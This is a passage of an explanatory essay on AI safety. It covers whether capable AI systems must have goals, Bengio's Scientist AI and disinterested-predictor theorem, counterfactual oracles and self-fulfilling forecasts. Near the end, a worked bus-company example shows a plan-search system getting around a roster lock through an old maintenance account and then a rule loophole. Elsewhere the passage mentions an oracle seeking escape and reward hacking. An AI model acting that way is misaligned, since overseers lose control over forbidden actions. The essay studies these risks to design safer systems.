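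A commenter on Soares's post also doubted that observant aliens would have been fooled, since an Egyptian papyrus from around 1850 BCE contains recipes for contraceptives. If a system's wants diverge from the training target in small ways early on, developers may be able to notice. Soares is more worried about a later stage, when the system must develop new tools to solve bigger problems than any it met in training.

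He also uses human evolution to support the link between success and wanting. Humans ended up with wants, he says, because having a target and returning to it is fundamental to getting a good meal or impressing one's friends. In the 2021 debate, Ngo explained much of this differently. Humans evolved in settings where they had to act in the world all day to survive, whereas developers can train an AI on mathematics or science. Intelligence and the pursuit of goals may go together in people partly because of that history, which AI systems won't share.

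### Dangerous plans

Ngo suggested a system that makes plans much better than any human's but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to choose the plans. Any plan that works is a series of actions chosen for their results, and he didn't see why it should matter who carries them out. If a superintelligence designed a molecular machine, he saw no obvious difference in safety between the system sending the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself and people reading the sequence and retyping it into an email.

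To separate this point from the idea of a scheming mind, Yudkowsky proposed imagining a malfunctioning time machine that has no thoughts and simply produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the time machine's outputs will reflect that fact. Yudkowsky calls choosing actions by their results "consequentialism", a usage unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. He told Ngo that the consequentialism is in "the work you're trying to do" and not in the system that does it.

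Soares, who moderated the debate, illustrated the argument with a plan for founding a technology company. Most such plans would fail, but suppose one would bring wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who followed it, whatever their competitors did. It would have to include ways to notice when things are going wrong and get back on course, such as instructions for finding a rival's psychological weak points and putting pressure on them. Soares thinks these methods make the plan frightening regardless of where it came from, because they could be used to pursue almost any goal.

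A good plan also has to avoid working against itself. Soares gave the example of a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which wastes an orange. He compared a plan whose steps all work together to a laser, which has to be refocused in fog and redirected around mirrors to hit a small, distant target. People who try to stop or change the plan are obstacles to it, like the fog and mirrors. For them to succeed, the plan would have to correct for every kind of interference except theirs, which Soares considered a very unnatural requirement.

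The bus company's printed schedule is harmless because it does very little. A plan that was certain to take 38 buses off the road would have to do much more. It would need to include responses to a drivers' strike and to a city council order to put the buses back. People could carry out every step without realizing what the whole plan would accomplish.

This argument doesn't require the system to want anything, so it could apply even to an oracle with no goals. It therefore shows that some solutions are dangerous to carry out, not that a system that solves hard problems pursues goals. Ngo made this distinction by arguing that a planner can reason about how to achieve goals without being a consequentialist itself, because it doesn't choose its own outputs as a means of achieving anything. People can also read a plan, ask questions and refuse to follow it, though this protects them less as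 plans become harder to understand.

Yudkowsky conceded that one could coherently describe a planner that solves only hypothetical problems, and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he worried that a small change, perhaps a single line of code, could turn it into the dangerous kind of system without giving it any new drives. Someone would only have to describe the real world to it as its hypothetical and connect its answers to machines that carried them out.

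He also thought that the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe but useless. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases Wentworth as saying, similarly, that the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", though people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

How difficult does the search have to be? Ngo raised this in a comment on the dialogue, which used curing cancer as its example. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks:

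- beating a chess grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was unproved at the time
- founding a billion-dollar company
- taking over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy, so the difference must lie in the task. Another commenter guessed that it depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world, so that a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis but not start the company. Ngo found this reasonable but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. The argument gives no way to tell which tasks are hard enough, which is a serious weakness if one wants to apply it to a particular system.

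Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens by default, not about every possible design. He told Ngo that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space" and corrected several summaries that had him saying otherwise. He thought it plausible that people could build a machine that was superhuman at proving formal theorems but was not an agent. In his analogy, one could in principle build a system that drives red cars and can't drive blue ones, but the first good driver of red cars that training produces will almost certainly be able to drive blue cars too. Likewise, he expected the first systems that could solve very hard problems about the real world to have general skills that also suit them to taking control of it.

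That is a prediction about engineering, and the engineering evidence in 2021 was mixed. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Soares acknowledged that GPT and similar systems had gone further than he expected on what he called shallow patterns, but he still predicted that they wouldn't go far enough to save the world or destroy it.

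### Wants that a prompt can change

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, wrote one of the main replies to Soares's 2023 post. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. AI systems were already managing longer and longer tasks, and he thought that if they still didn't seem to want much, this should count as evidence against the connection. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI could do until it wanted things.

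Another commenter answered with a test that Soares had suggested elsewhere. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it produced certain ideas that people have had since. This would be a good test of original thinking, but a model could pass it without overcoming any obstacles in the world.

Christiano also proposed a way to tell skill from wanting. People ask a system which action would lead to the most X, and it answers well. Then they ask which action would lead to the most Y. If its answer still favours X, it wants X in a sense that should worry people, but if it serves Y equally well, the system may simply be good at working out what leads to what. For example, the bus company could ask for a plan that uses as few buses as possible, and then for one that gives passengers as much room as possible. A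 system that kept finding reasons to remove buses from the second plan would appear to have a lasting goal.

If a system switches from X to Y on request, this test shows only that it has assigned goals. Christiano accused Soares of moving between two meanings of "want". In the weaker sense, a system wants a result if it adapts to obstacles while doing what its prompt asks for, and people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But arguments about the dangers of AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, or to test for it. Showing that a system wants things in the weaker sense doesn't show that it would resist being tested or corrected.

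Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, defended Soares by accepting most of this. He said that language models with suitable prompts and scaffolding already want things to some extent, and that later systems would do so more. He agreed that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said "it would still count as wanting things". He pointed out that Soares's title was not about "hidden uncontrollable wanting". Kokotajlo preferred to settle whether capable systems have wants before arguing about whether people can see and control those wants. He doubted that people always could, because heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, might make its wants harder to see and change.

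Kokotajlo is right about the wording, since nothing in Soares's definition requires a want to be hidden or hard to change. Christiano is also right that this makes the definition a poor guide to danger. By the end, the two were close to agreement. Christiano said he would rather show people that AI agents already achieve goals, and warn them that more competent agents would be increasingly scary if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo replied that he was already telling people almost exactly that.

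Christiano thought that a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. If he is right, the variety of a system's training matters more than the length of its tasks, and a system could develop a worrying want without ever doing a long task.

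The AI researcher Alex Turner complained that the post made no falsifiable predictions, and offered one himself. He expected AI systems to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without pursuing any general goal across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it.

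But he didn't know how to measure "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. A commenter replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that measuring it would take substantial scientific progress. Turner suggested asking a group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Novels are a rather weak test in any case. Christiano noted that a writer can produce foreshadowing by deciding what will happen and then planting hints, and little in the world interferes with this. The behavior of the agents people were using by 2026 is more direct evidence about Soares's claim.

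### Byrnes's three ways out

In a later review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, called its main insight a "duality". Language models don't seem to try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own, which reassures people who worry about AI but disappoints people who want an AI that can found and run a company. The second group is trying to fix this, and to the extent that they succeed, they will take away what reassured the first. Byrnes sees a similar duality between an AI that finds unconventional solutions, which people like, and one that reward hacks, which means getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

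Byrnes thought this was important but not new, and he voted strongly against including the post in a collection of the best posts of 2023. He found it unclear what Soares was arguing against, and objected that the post left out the real reasons for hope. He thought nothing in it proves that disaster is coming, and he listed three ways things could go well, at least in principle.

One reply is that an AI could want to achieve a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people can. If the wish to act well were strong enough, the AI would follow it whenever the two conflicted. A dispatching system of this kind would work hard to run 362 buses, but would tell the company it had failed rather than quietly cancel a late-night service. On this view, success still requires wanting, but the wanting doesn't have to be single-minded. Developers would have to instil the right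 second want, which is difficult if Soares is right that training tends to produce something other than what they intended.

Developers might also be able to build the want so that it never makes betrayal look attractive, even in situations unlike any in training. Byrnes had in mind training methods that evaluate how a system works as well as what it achieves. He was sceptical about the practicalities but thought the idea was sound.

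People could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. Despite the economic pressure to do otherwise, they could use oracles, which only answer questions, and keep humans involved in the decisions. Humans would then notice each obstacle and redirect the work toward the goal. How much people would give up by doing this depends on how much of a hard problem an AI can solve without doing those things itself.

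## The case that a system can solve problems without pursuing ends

Byrnes suggested using oracles and leaving the goals to people, which works only if a system can be very good at finding answers without pursuing ends of its own. Some philosophers argue that this is possible because knowledge alone never produces a goal. Some AI researchers have tried to design a system with extensive knowledge but no goals.

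### Beliefs, desires and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess better than any human. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) thought such a program could not turn into a general agent, one that acts in many different situations, just by becoming more intelligent. They disagreed with Bostrom, who had suggested that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from powerful search.

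Jebari and Lundborg start from the belief-desire account of action, which philosophers often trace to David Hume. To act, an agent needs a belief about how the world is and a desire about how it should be. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach, but no amount of detail determines which destination to choose. In this sense, an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything. Jebari and Lundborg will attribute beliefs and desires to any system, even a thermostat, if doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

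On one account, a desire is *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. Together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere it would produce a different one. AlphaZero desires only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. That can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire unrelated to the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, then with the right beliefs it would try to persuade people to play.

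Agents also acquire beliefs and desires differently. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking can't show that a wish for rain is mistaken. Jebari and Lundborg therefore argue that an agent can pick up new beliefs by itself, but a new desire has to come from a desire it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. The desires an agent derives for itself are never more productive than the ones it started with, so AlphaZero could learn any number of facts and still have no desires about anything except chess positions.

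Jebari and Lundborg apply the same reasoning to a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer controls a character that rescues sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says the computer learns to preserve the character's life. Jebari and Lundborg say it has only learned which sequence of moves gets the highest score, and would not avoid a different predator. Likewise, a robot vacuum cleaner changes direction when it bumps into something, and the room usually ends up clean without the robot wanting it to be.

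Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion has an important exception. They imagine a machine called Iron Ore AI, which has a broad desire to produce pig iron but so little intelligence that its makers mistake it for a specialised tool. As it gets smarter, it learns that people's towns sit on ore. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they don't argue this at length. The exception now covers more than it seemed to in 2019, because people routinely give AI agents broad instructions in ordinary language.

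### Where a first desire comes from

Richard Ngo wrote a critical reply to Jebari and Lundborg. He asked how a machine gets its first desire if desires come only from other desires, and answered that training creates it. A neural network for playing the video game StarCraft has no desires before training, but it aims to win afterwards because the training algorithm has changed it. Ngo argued that the same process might produce a general agent if the training environment were complex enough.

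Jebari and Lundborg could reply that training is an outside influence, which their account allows. But that reply would make their conclusion much less reassuring, because nearly all modern AI systems get their abilities from training. Whether agency emerges "spontaneously" would then depend on whether we count the training algorithm as part of the agent, which Ngo considered an arbitrary choice. A commenter on his reply added that a language model such as GPT-3 might learn to behave like an agent simply because agents wrote the text it predicts.

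Ngo also objected to the claim that AlphaZero is superintelligent about chess positions. He said Jebari and Lundborg had misquoted Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, not its own goals. If achieving one's own goals were enough, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. He also preferred to say that a robot vacuum cleaner has no desires, rather than unproductive ones.

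This last point is mostly about words, but another commenter gave an example of why the distinction matters. A robot whose code just makes it twitch may look the same for a while as a robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible before somebody destroys it, but only the second has any reason to stop people from destroying it.

Despite these objections, Ngo agreed that it is "reasonable and indeed necessary" to separate agency from intelligence. He thought this would mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

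The philosophical argument therefore holds in a modest form. Learning more facts doesn't by itself give a system a new final goal, but training can. We can also infer little about strong AI from the argument, because its main example can only play board games. An oracle that answered questions on every subject would need something to make it answer. If that were a desire, it would work in so many situations that it would be very productive by Jebari and Lundborg's definition. Depending on how people train it, though, such a system might answer without any desire to.

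### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the best-known attempt to design such a system, called *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the observed data and estimates how probable each theory is. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability of a possible answer Y, given a question X. For the bus company, X could describe the timetable, the depots and the drivers' breaks, and Y could be "362 buses are enough".

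Estimating probabilities is not quite the same as solving problems. In Newell and Simon's terms, a probability estimate is closer to a test than to a generator, so a system that can test whether a schedule will work still needs a way to propose schedules. Bengio and colleagues mention neural networks that learn to generate candidates in proportion to their probability, so a Scientist AI could in principle propose schedules too.

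They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.
- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances.
- *Goal-directedness* is having preferences about what happens in the environment.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act in the world) and goal-directedness to be dangerous in the most worrying ways, so removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but not goal-directed, and it would have few affordances because it could only output probabilities.

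Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A predictor that people train only for accuracy is supposed to fail. To see why, suppose it snows on 30% of days like tomorrow. A common training method gives a predictor that announces probability q a score of log q if it snows and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its average score is

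0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = 0.3. The formula treats snow and dry weather in the same way, so the predictor does best by announcing the true probability. If the developers count snowy days twice, the first weight becomes 0.6, and the best forecast rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor with lopsided weights like these does have a preference. But so far it is only a preference about what to announce. Overstating the chance of snow doesn't make it snow.

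By this test, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed either. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards, by training it to give responses that people like. Bengio and colleagues also object to relying on text prediction because people write falsehoods. If the training text includes "AI will never surpass humans", a text predictor learns that people write such things. A Scientist AI should instead estimate whether the statement is true.

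### Forecasts that make themselves true

Snow is an easy case because forecasts don't affect it. Suppose the bus company asks an oracle how likely it is that a night route will still be running in a year, and acts on the answer. If the forecast is 50% or more, the company advertises the route and adds buses, and the route has an 80% chance of surviving. If the forecast is lower, the company cuts the service, and the chance drops to 5%. Without a forecast, the company would leave the route alone, and the chance would be 40%.

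Two forecasts come true here: 80% and 5%. Suppose people train the oracle with a standard penalty for inaccuracy, which is (1 − q)² if the route survives and q² if it closes. The average penalties are

Forecast of 80%: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Forecast of 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

The gloomy forecast gets the smaller penalty because a neglected route is easier to predict than a thriving one. After enough cases like this, training could teach the oracle to give forecasts that close bus routes, although nobody rewarded it for closing one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes this kind of incentive, toward self-fulfilling forecasts with less uncertain outcomes, as undesirable even if the forecasts are roughly accurate.

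*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a model steers events toward outcomes that are easy to predict. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. Repeated predictions of simple experiments could be a sign of such steering.

The night route is therefore a reason to doubt the claim that a predictor trained only for accuracy has no preferences between outcomes. The claim is plausible only when the predictor's forecasts can't affect the outcomes used to score them.

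Researchers who study oracles have known about this for years. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made an even more pessimistic assumption, that the oracle is already an agent that wants to escape and knows an answer that would persuade its users to release it. Restricting a system to answering questions does nothing to remove such a goal. They proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anybody reads the answer. Its reward is

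R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it, F is what actually happens, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy. An answer that people read earns nothing, and an answer that earns something can't influence anybody. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes this point with diagrams of what affects what: whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

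 In the ordinary oracles that *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* examines, the system has both.

For the night route, the counterfactual oracle's best answer is 40%, the chance of survival if nobody sees a forecast. But the company sees the forecast and cuts the service because 40% is below its threshold, so the real chance falls to 5%. The oracle's honest answer helped to close the route, even though the oracle had no incentive to close it.

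Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would have made without one, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that number raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have been correct only at 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when people read them.

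*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning should prevent what it predicts. If an oracle says the brakes on bus 214 will fail this month, the mechanics replace them and the forecast turns out false. Scoring the oracle on what actually happens would penalise it for the warning, but the counterfactual design would not.

The design limits what people can ask, because somebody has to find out the right answer even when the forecast stays hidden. A question about whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if people would test the treatment anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. This leaves little room for manipulation, but even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling.

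### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the Scientist AI proposal into a more formal design. They call the predictor disinterested because it is meant to have no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about. They want a training process that is very unlikely to produce preferences, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an agent and try to contain it. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system but doesn't report building one.

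The first step in the design is to sort the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements go in as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the society wrote this. During training, the predictor must also estimate whether each such claim is true.

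Sorting the data is part of the paper's answer to the objection that a good predictor has to model agents and might become one. To forecast a drivers' strike, a predictor has to represent what the drivers want and how far they will go to get it. But it can believe that drivers want higher pay without adopting that goal. The danger of becoming an agent is greater for a system that learns to continue human text, because the most likely continuation of a blackmailer's letter is more blackmail. The disinterested predictor would instead estimate the probability that the blackmailer will write a particular sentence.

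Next comes the target of training. The developers choose a *prior*, P₀, which assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before the predictor sees any data. The target is the *posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating the prior on a dataset Dₙ by the rules of probability:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The training objective measures how far the predictor's outputs are from these probabilities and is zero only if they match exactly. The dataset is complete before training starts, so no prediction can change it. The night-route oracle was different because people scored it against outcomes that its own forecasts had influenced.

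Training must also leave something out. No part of it may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. This rules out several common practices:

- rewarding the predictor for results in the world, or for answers that users like
- saving several versions during training and keeping the one that proves most accurate after release
- feeding the outcomes of the predictor's own forecasts back into the same training run

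Developers may add those outcomes, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later training run. The predictor can also learn to answer questions about consequences, such as how likely a strike is if the company announces a pay freeze, but training can't reward it for causing or preventing the strike.

### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues express the idea of having no stake in the future as a symmetry. Take a reshuffling σ of all the ways the world could go, which leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such reshuffling,

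Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If two futures differ only in ways that the prior treats evenly, the predictor must treat them evenly too. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling such futures doesn't change how it updates the predictor. The design requires this of the training process, not of every predictor along the way, because a partly trained predictor will treat some of these futures unevenly by mistake.

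One of the paper's examples shows the kind of steering that the symmetry prevents. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of a rise equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is correct, so accuracy doesn't restrict which one the predictor chooses. It could steer the number toward 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

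But this world has a mirror image, with up and down swapped, that is just as likely under the prior. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a rise at −3 must therefore forecast a 25% chance of a rise at 3. It can't steer to 5, because that would require a 75% forecast at both −3 and 3.

The symmetry doesn't rule out steering the number to zero, because pushing it up from below zero and down from above stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the protection depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which they don't analyse. This gap is substantial because the survival and closure of a night route aren't mirror images of each other, and past events usually make one more likely than the other. Any protection would have to come from subtler symmetries, such as those among random events that nobody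 can predict.

### What the theorem proves

Even if the target of training is harmless, a real predictor will only approximate it, and some approximations might be dangerous. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous one.

It starts with a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety check, would raise the odds of H by more than a chosen amount compared with releasing no answers. At every stage of training,

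P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Imagine a huge number of randomly initialised predictors, sorted into groups by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

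The proof starts from the dangerous share of each group, which is at most R before training. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C × R in every group and therefore overall. This bound is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. Suppose the predictor checks the safety of a mental-health chatbot's replies, and that seriously harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of them. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

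The figure of 10^−20,000 depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues present it only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that fails to predict the harm of flattering one vulnerable user will probably fail to predict it for the next 99, so one underlying error could have the same effect as thousands of coordinated ones. Bengio and colleagues concede that their argument for a small R could fail if the training objective barely penalised the dangerous kind of error.

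The theorem is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with two quantities that researchers can investigate. For example, finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores would refute the claim that R is small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because researchers might have missed them.

Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely on a simpler result in the paper. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the safety check, the predictor will be too in the limit. People can infer little from this about the predictors they would have in the meantime.

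### Tools and choices outside the predictor

A system that solves hard problems may need to search databases, run simulations or carry out experiments, which all look like the work of an agent. Bengio and colleagues assign this work to a scaffold, or to people. The scaffold can call a tool and give the result to the predictor as extra information, but only to reduce error on the current question. Any new documents must go through the same sorting as the training data. If the scaffold learns which tools to call, developers must reward it for better predictions, not for effects in the world. Training the predictor through interaction with the world would violate the theorem's assumptions.

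The scaffold also runs the safety check. Before releasing an answer, it queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of H compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The scaffold therefore does choose outputs by their consequences, but it follows explicit rules that people can inspect. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about what criterion a planner would use to choose its plans. The scaffold contains the criteria for acting on the predictor's answers, which depend on the evidence.

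Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. For example, the bus company could connect a predictor to software that tries out possible schedules and sends the best one to the depots. The theorem would not cover the combined system.

The scaffold also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts. The design treats announcing a forecast as an intervention in the world, whose effects the predictor can estimate like any others. For the night route, its estimates would be:

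| If the company hears | The route's chance of surviving is |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% |
| Nothing | 40% |

Each row has one right answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. A forecast q is consistent if it remains correct after the company hears it:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

Here "do" means that the forecast is set from outside. Both 80% and 5% are consistent forecasts, and the scaffold selects one using written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the forecast with less predicted harm. This answers the objection that rewarding accuracy also rewards influence, provided that training excludes the effects of the predictor's answers. The answers still have effects, and someone has to decide which effects are better.

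Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, wants to remove even an oracle's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. In one example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if the oracle gave it. The oracle therefore has to choose among them on grounds that her question didn't supply, and its choice affects her future. Heitzig doesn't think it helps to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer, because that forecast describes the wrong world for anyone who reads it.

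Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted some part of it, or none of it, and acted accordingly. Several sets may qualify, so the oracle always reports the smallest.

Under the simplest version of the rule, the oracle reports a single range. For the night route, the range must include 40%, the chance if the company hears nothing. It must also include 5%, because the company cuts the service if it hears 40%, and the chance then falls to 5%. Any forecast between the two also leads to 5%, so the oracle reports "5% to 40%".

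The oracle has nothing left to choose, but the company will read this range and cut the service. Heitzig accepts that, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. The rule also leaves out 80%, which would have come true if the oracle had announced it. A variant includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but in a worked version of the startup example it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so the people designing the oracle would still have to choose.

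### Objections that remain

The predictor might contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having the system state the reasons behind its predictions in ordinary language, and by training it so that these reasons have to contribute to accuracy. They say this is only a partial solution. A hidden process that pursued its own goal could still give sensible reasons while underestimating the risks that mattered. They respond that such a process would need many coordinated errors, but the strength of that response depends on the sizes of R and C, which haven't been measured.

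The predictor could also be honest but wrong, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The paper defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would actually happen. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the safety check may fail to block it, and the predictor won't count as dangerous under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse of honest answers, questions designed to trick the predictor, or interactions among several predictors.

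It is also unclear how good such a predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could keep the predictive abilities of today's language models, because sorting the data adds information without removing any. But they don't test this, and their design requires training a new model from scratch. Their guarantees of accuracy apply as data and computing power approach infinity. If the predictor is accurate enough, it could meet a definition of strong AI that requires only answers, but it would not meet OpenAI's unless people built an agent around it.

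## The case that the two come together in use

In the third position, a system could answer very hard questions without pursuing anything. The main claim is that building an agent around such a predictor might take very little work. On this view, people also have good reasons to do it.

### Picking the plan with the best score

*Plan search* means generating candidate plans, predicting their results and picking the one that scores best. Suppose the bus company has an honest forecaster with no stake in what happens, like the one Bengio and colleagues want to build. At nine in the evening, the driver of tomorrow's 5:40 bus calls in sick. The software locks the roster overnight, and only the duty manager may change it. The company asks the forecaster how likely each of three plans is to get the 5:40 covered. It gives these answers, which are invented numbers, like the others in this example:

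| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ask the duty manager for permission to change the roster | 0.60 |
| Wait until the lock lifts at 5 a.m. | 0.20 |
| Change the roster through an old maintenance account that gets around the lock | 0.90 |

A human dispatcher who read this table would probably phone the manager. But suppose a programmer adds one line of code and connects the result to the roster software:

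chosen plan = the plan with the highest P(success)

The combined system uses the maintenance account, which is a forbidden step toward a goal the company set. It does this even though no part of it has a desire to get around the lock, since the forecaster only estimated three probabilities and the new line only compares them.

A single choice like this can't recover from surprises, so it isn't yet goal-directed behaviour in the full sense. For that, the programmer needs to add a loop, only a few lines long, that gets new forecasts after every action and chooses again. If the replacement driver doesn't answer the phone, the program finds another driver in the next round.

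The dispatcher would have done better because she cared about the lock, which the score ignores. The programmer can include it:

score = P(success) − c × P(the plan breaks the lock)

If c is 0.5, the maintenance account scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which is lower than the 0.60 for asking permission. But the penalty only lowers the score of a plan that breaks the lock and doesn't rule the plan out. If the manager is on a flight and asking has only a 0.05 chance of working, the maintenance account scores highest again, because waiting scores 0.20. To prevent this, the programmer could make c larger or reject every plan that breaks the lock, whatever its chance of success.

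Either way, the program needs a definition of breaking the lock. Suppose the programmer defines it as any change to the roster file overnight. The search then finds a fourth plan, which leaves the file alone and messages two drivers to tell them to swap shifts. The forecaster gives this plan a 0.85 chance, and it incurs no penalty, so it ranks first. The company locked the roster so that nobody would reassign drivers overnight without the manager, and the system has now reassigned two of them.

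A better search is more likely to find such gaps. If one candidate plan in a hundred gets around the rule effectively without being penalised, a program that considers three independent candidates has about a 3% chance of finding such a plan, and one that considers 500 has over a 99% chance. The larger search will also find more legitimate plans, and one of those may score higher, so the program won't always choose the loophole. Genewein and colleagues report that groups of AI agents have repeatedly found behaviour that automated evaluators couldn't detect.

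### What the world-model theorem proves

To forecast the results of plans, a system needs a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from each possible action. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether, conversely, a system that can achieve many goals must contain such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

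Richens and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It has at least two possible actions, and the odds of each result never change.
- The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.
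- The agent is competent. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short.

They prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out how the environment behaves, with an error of at most

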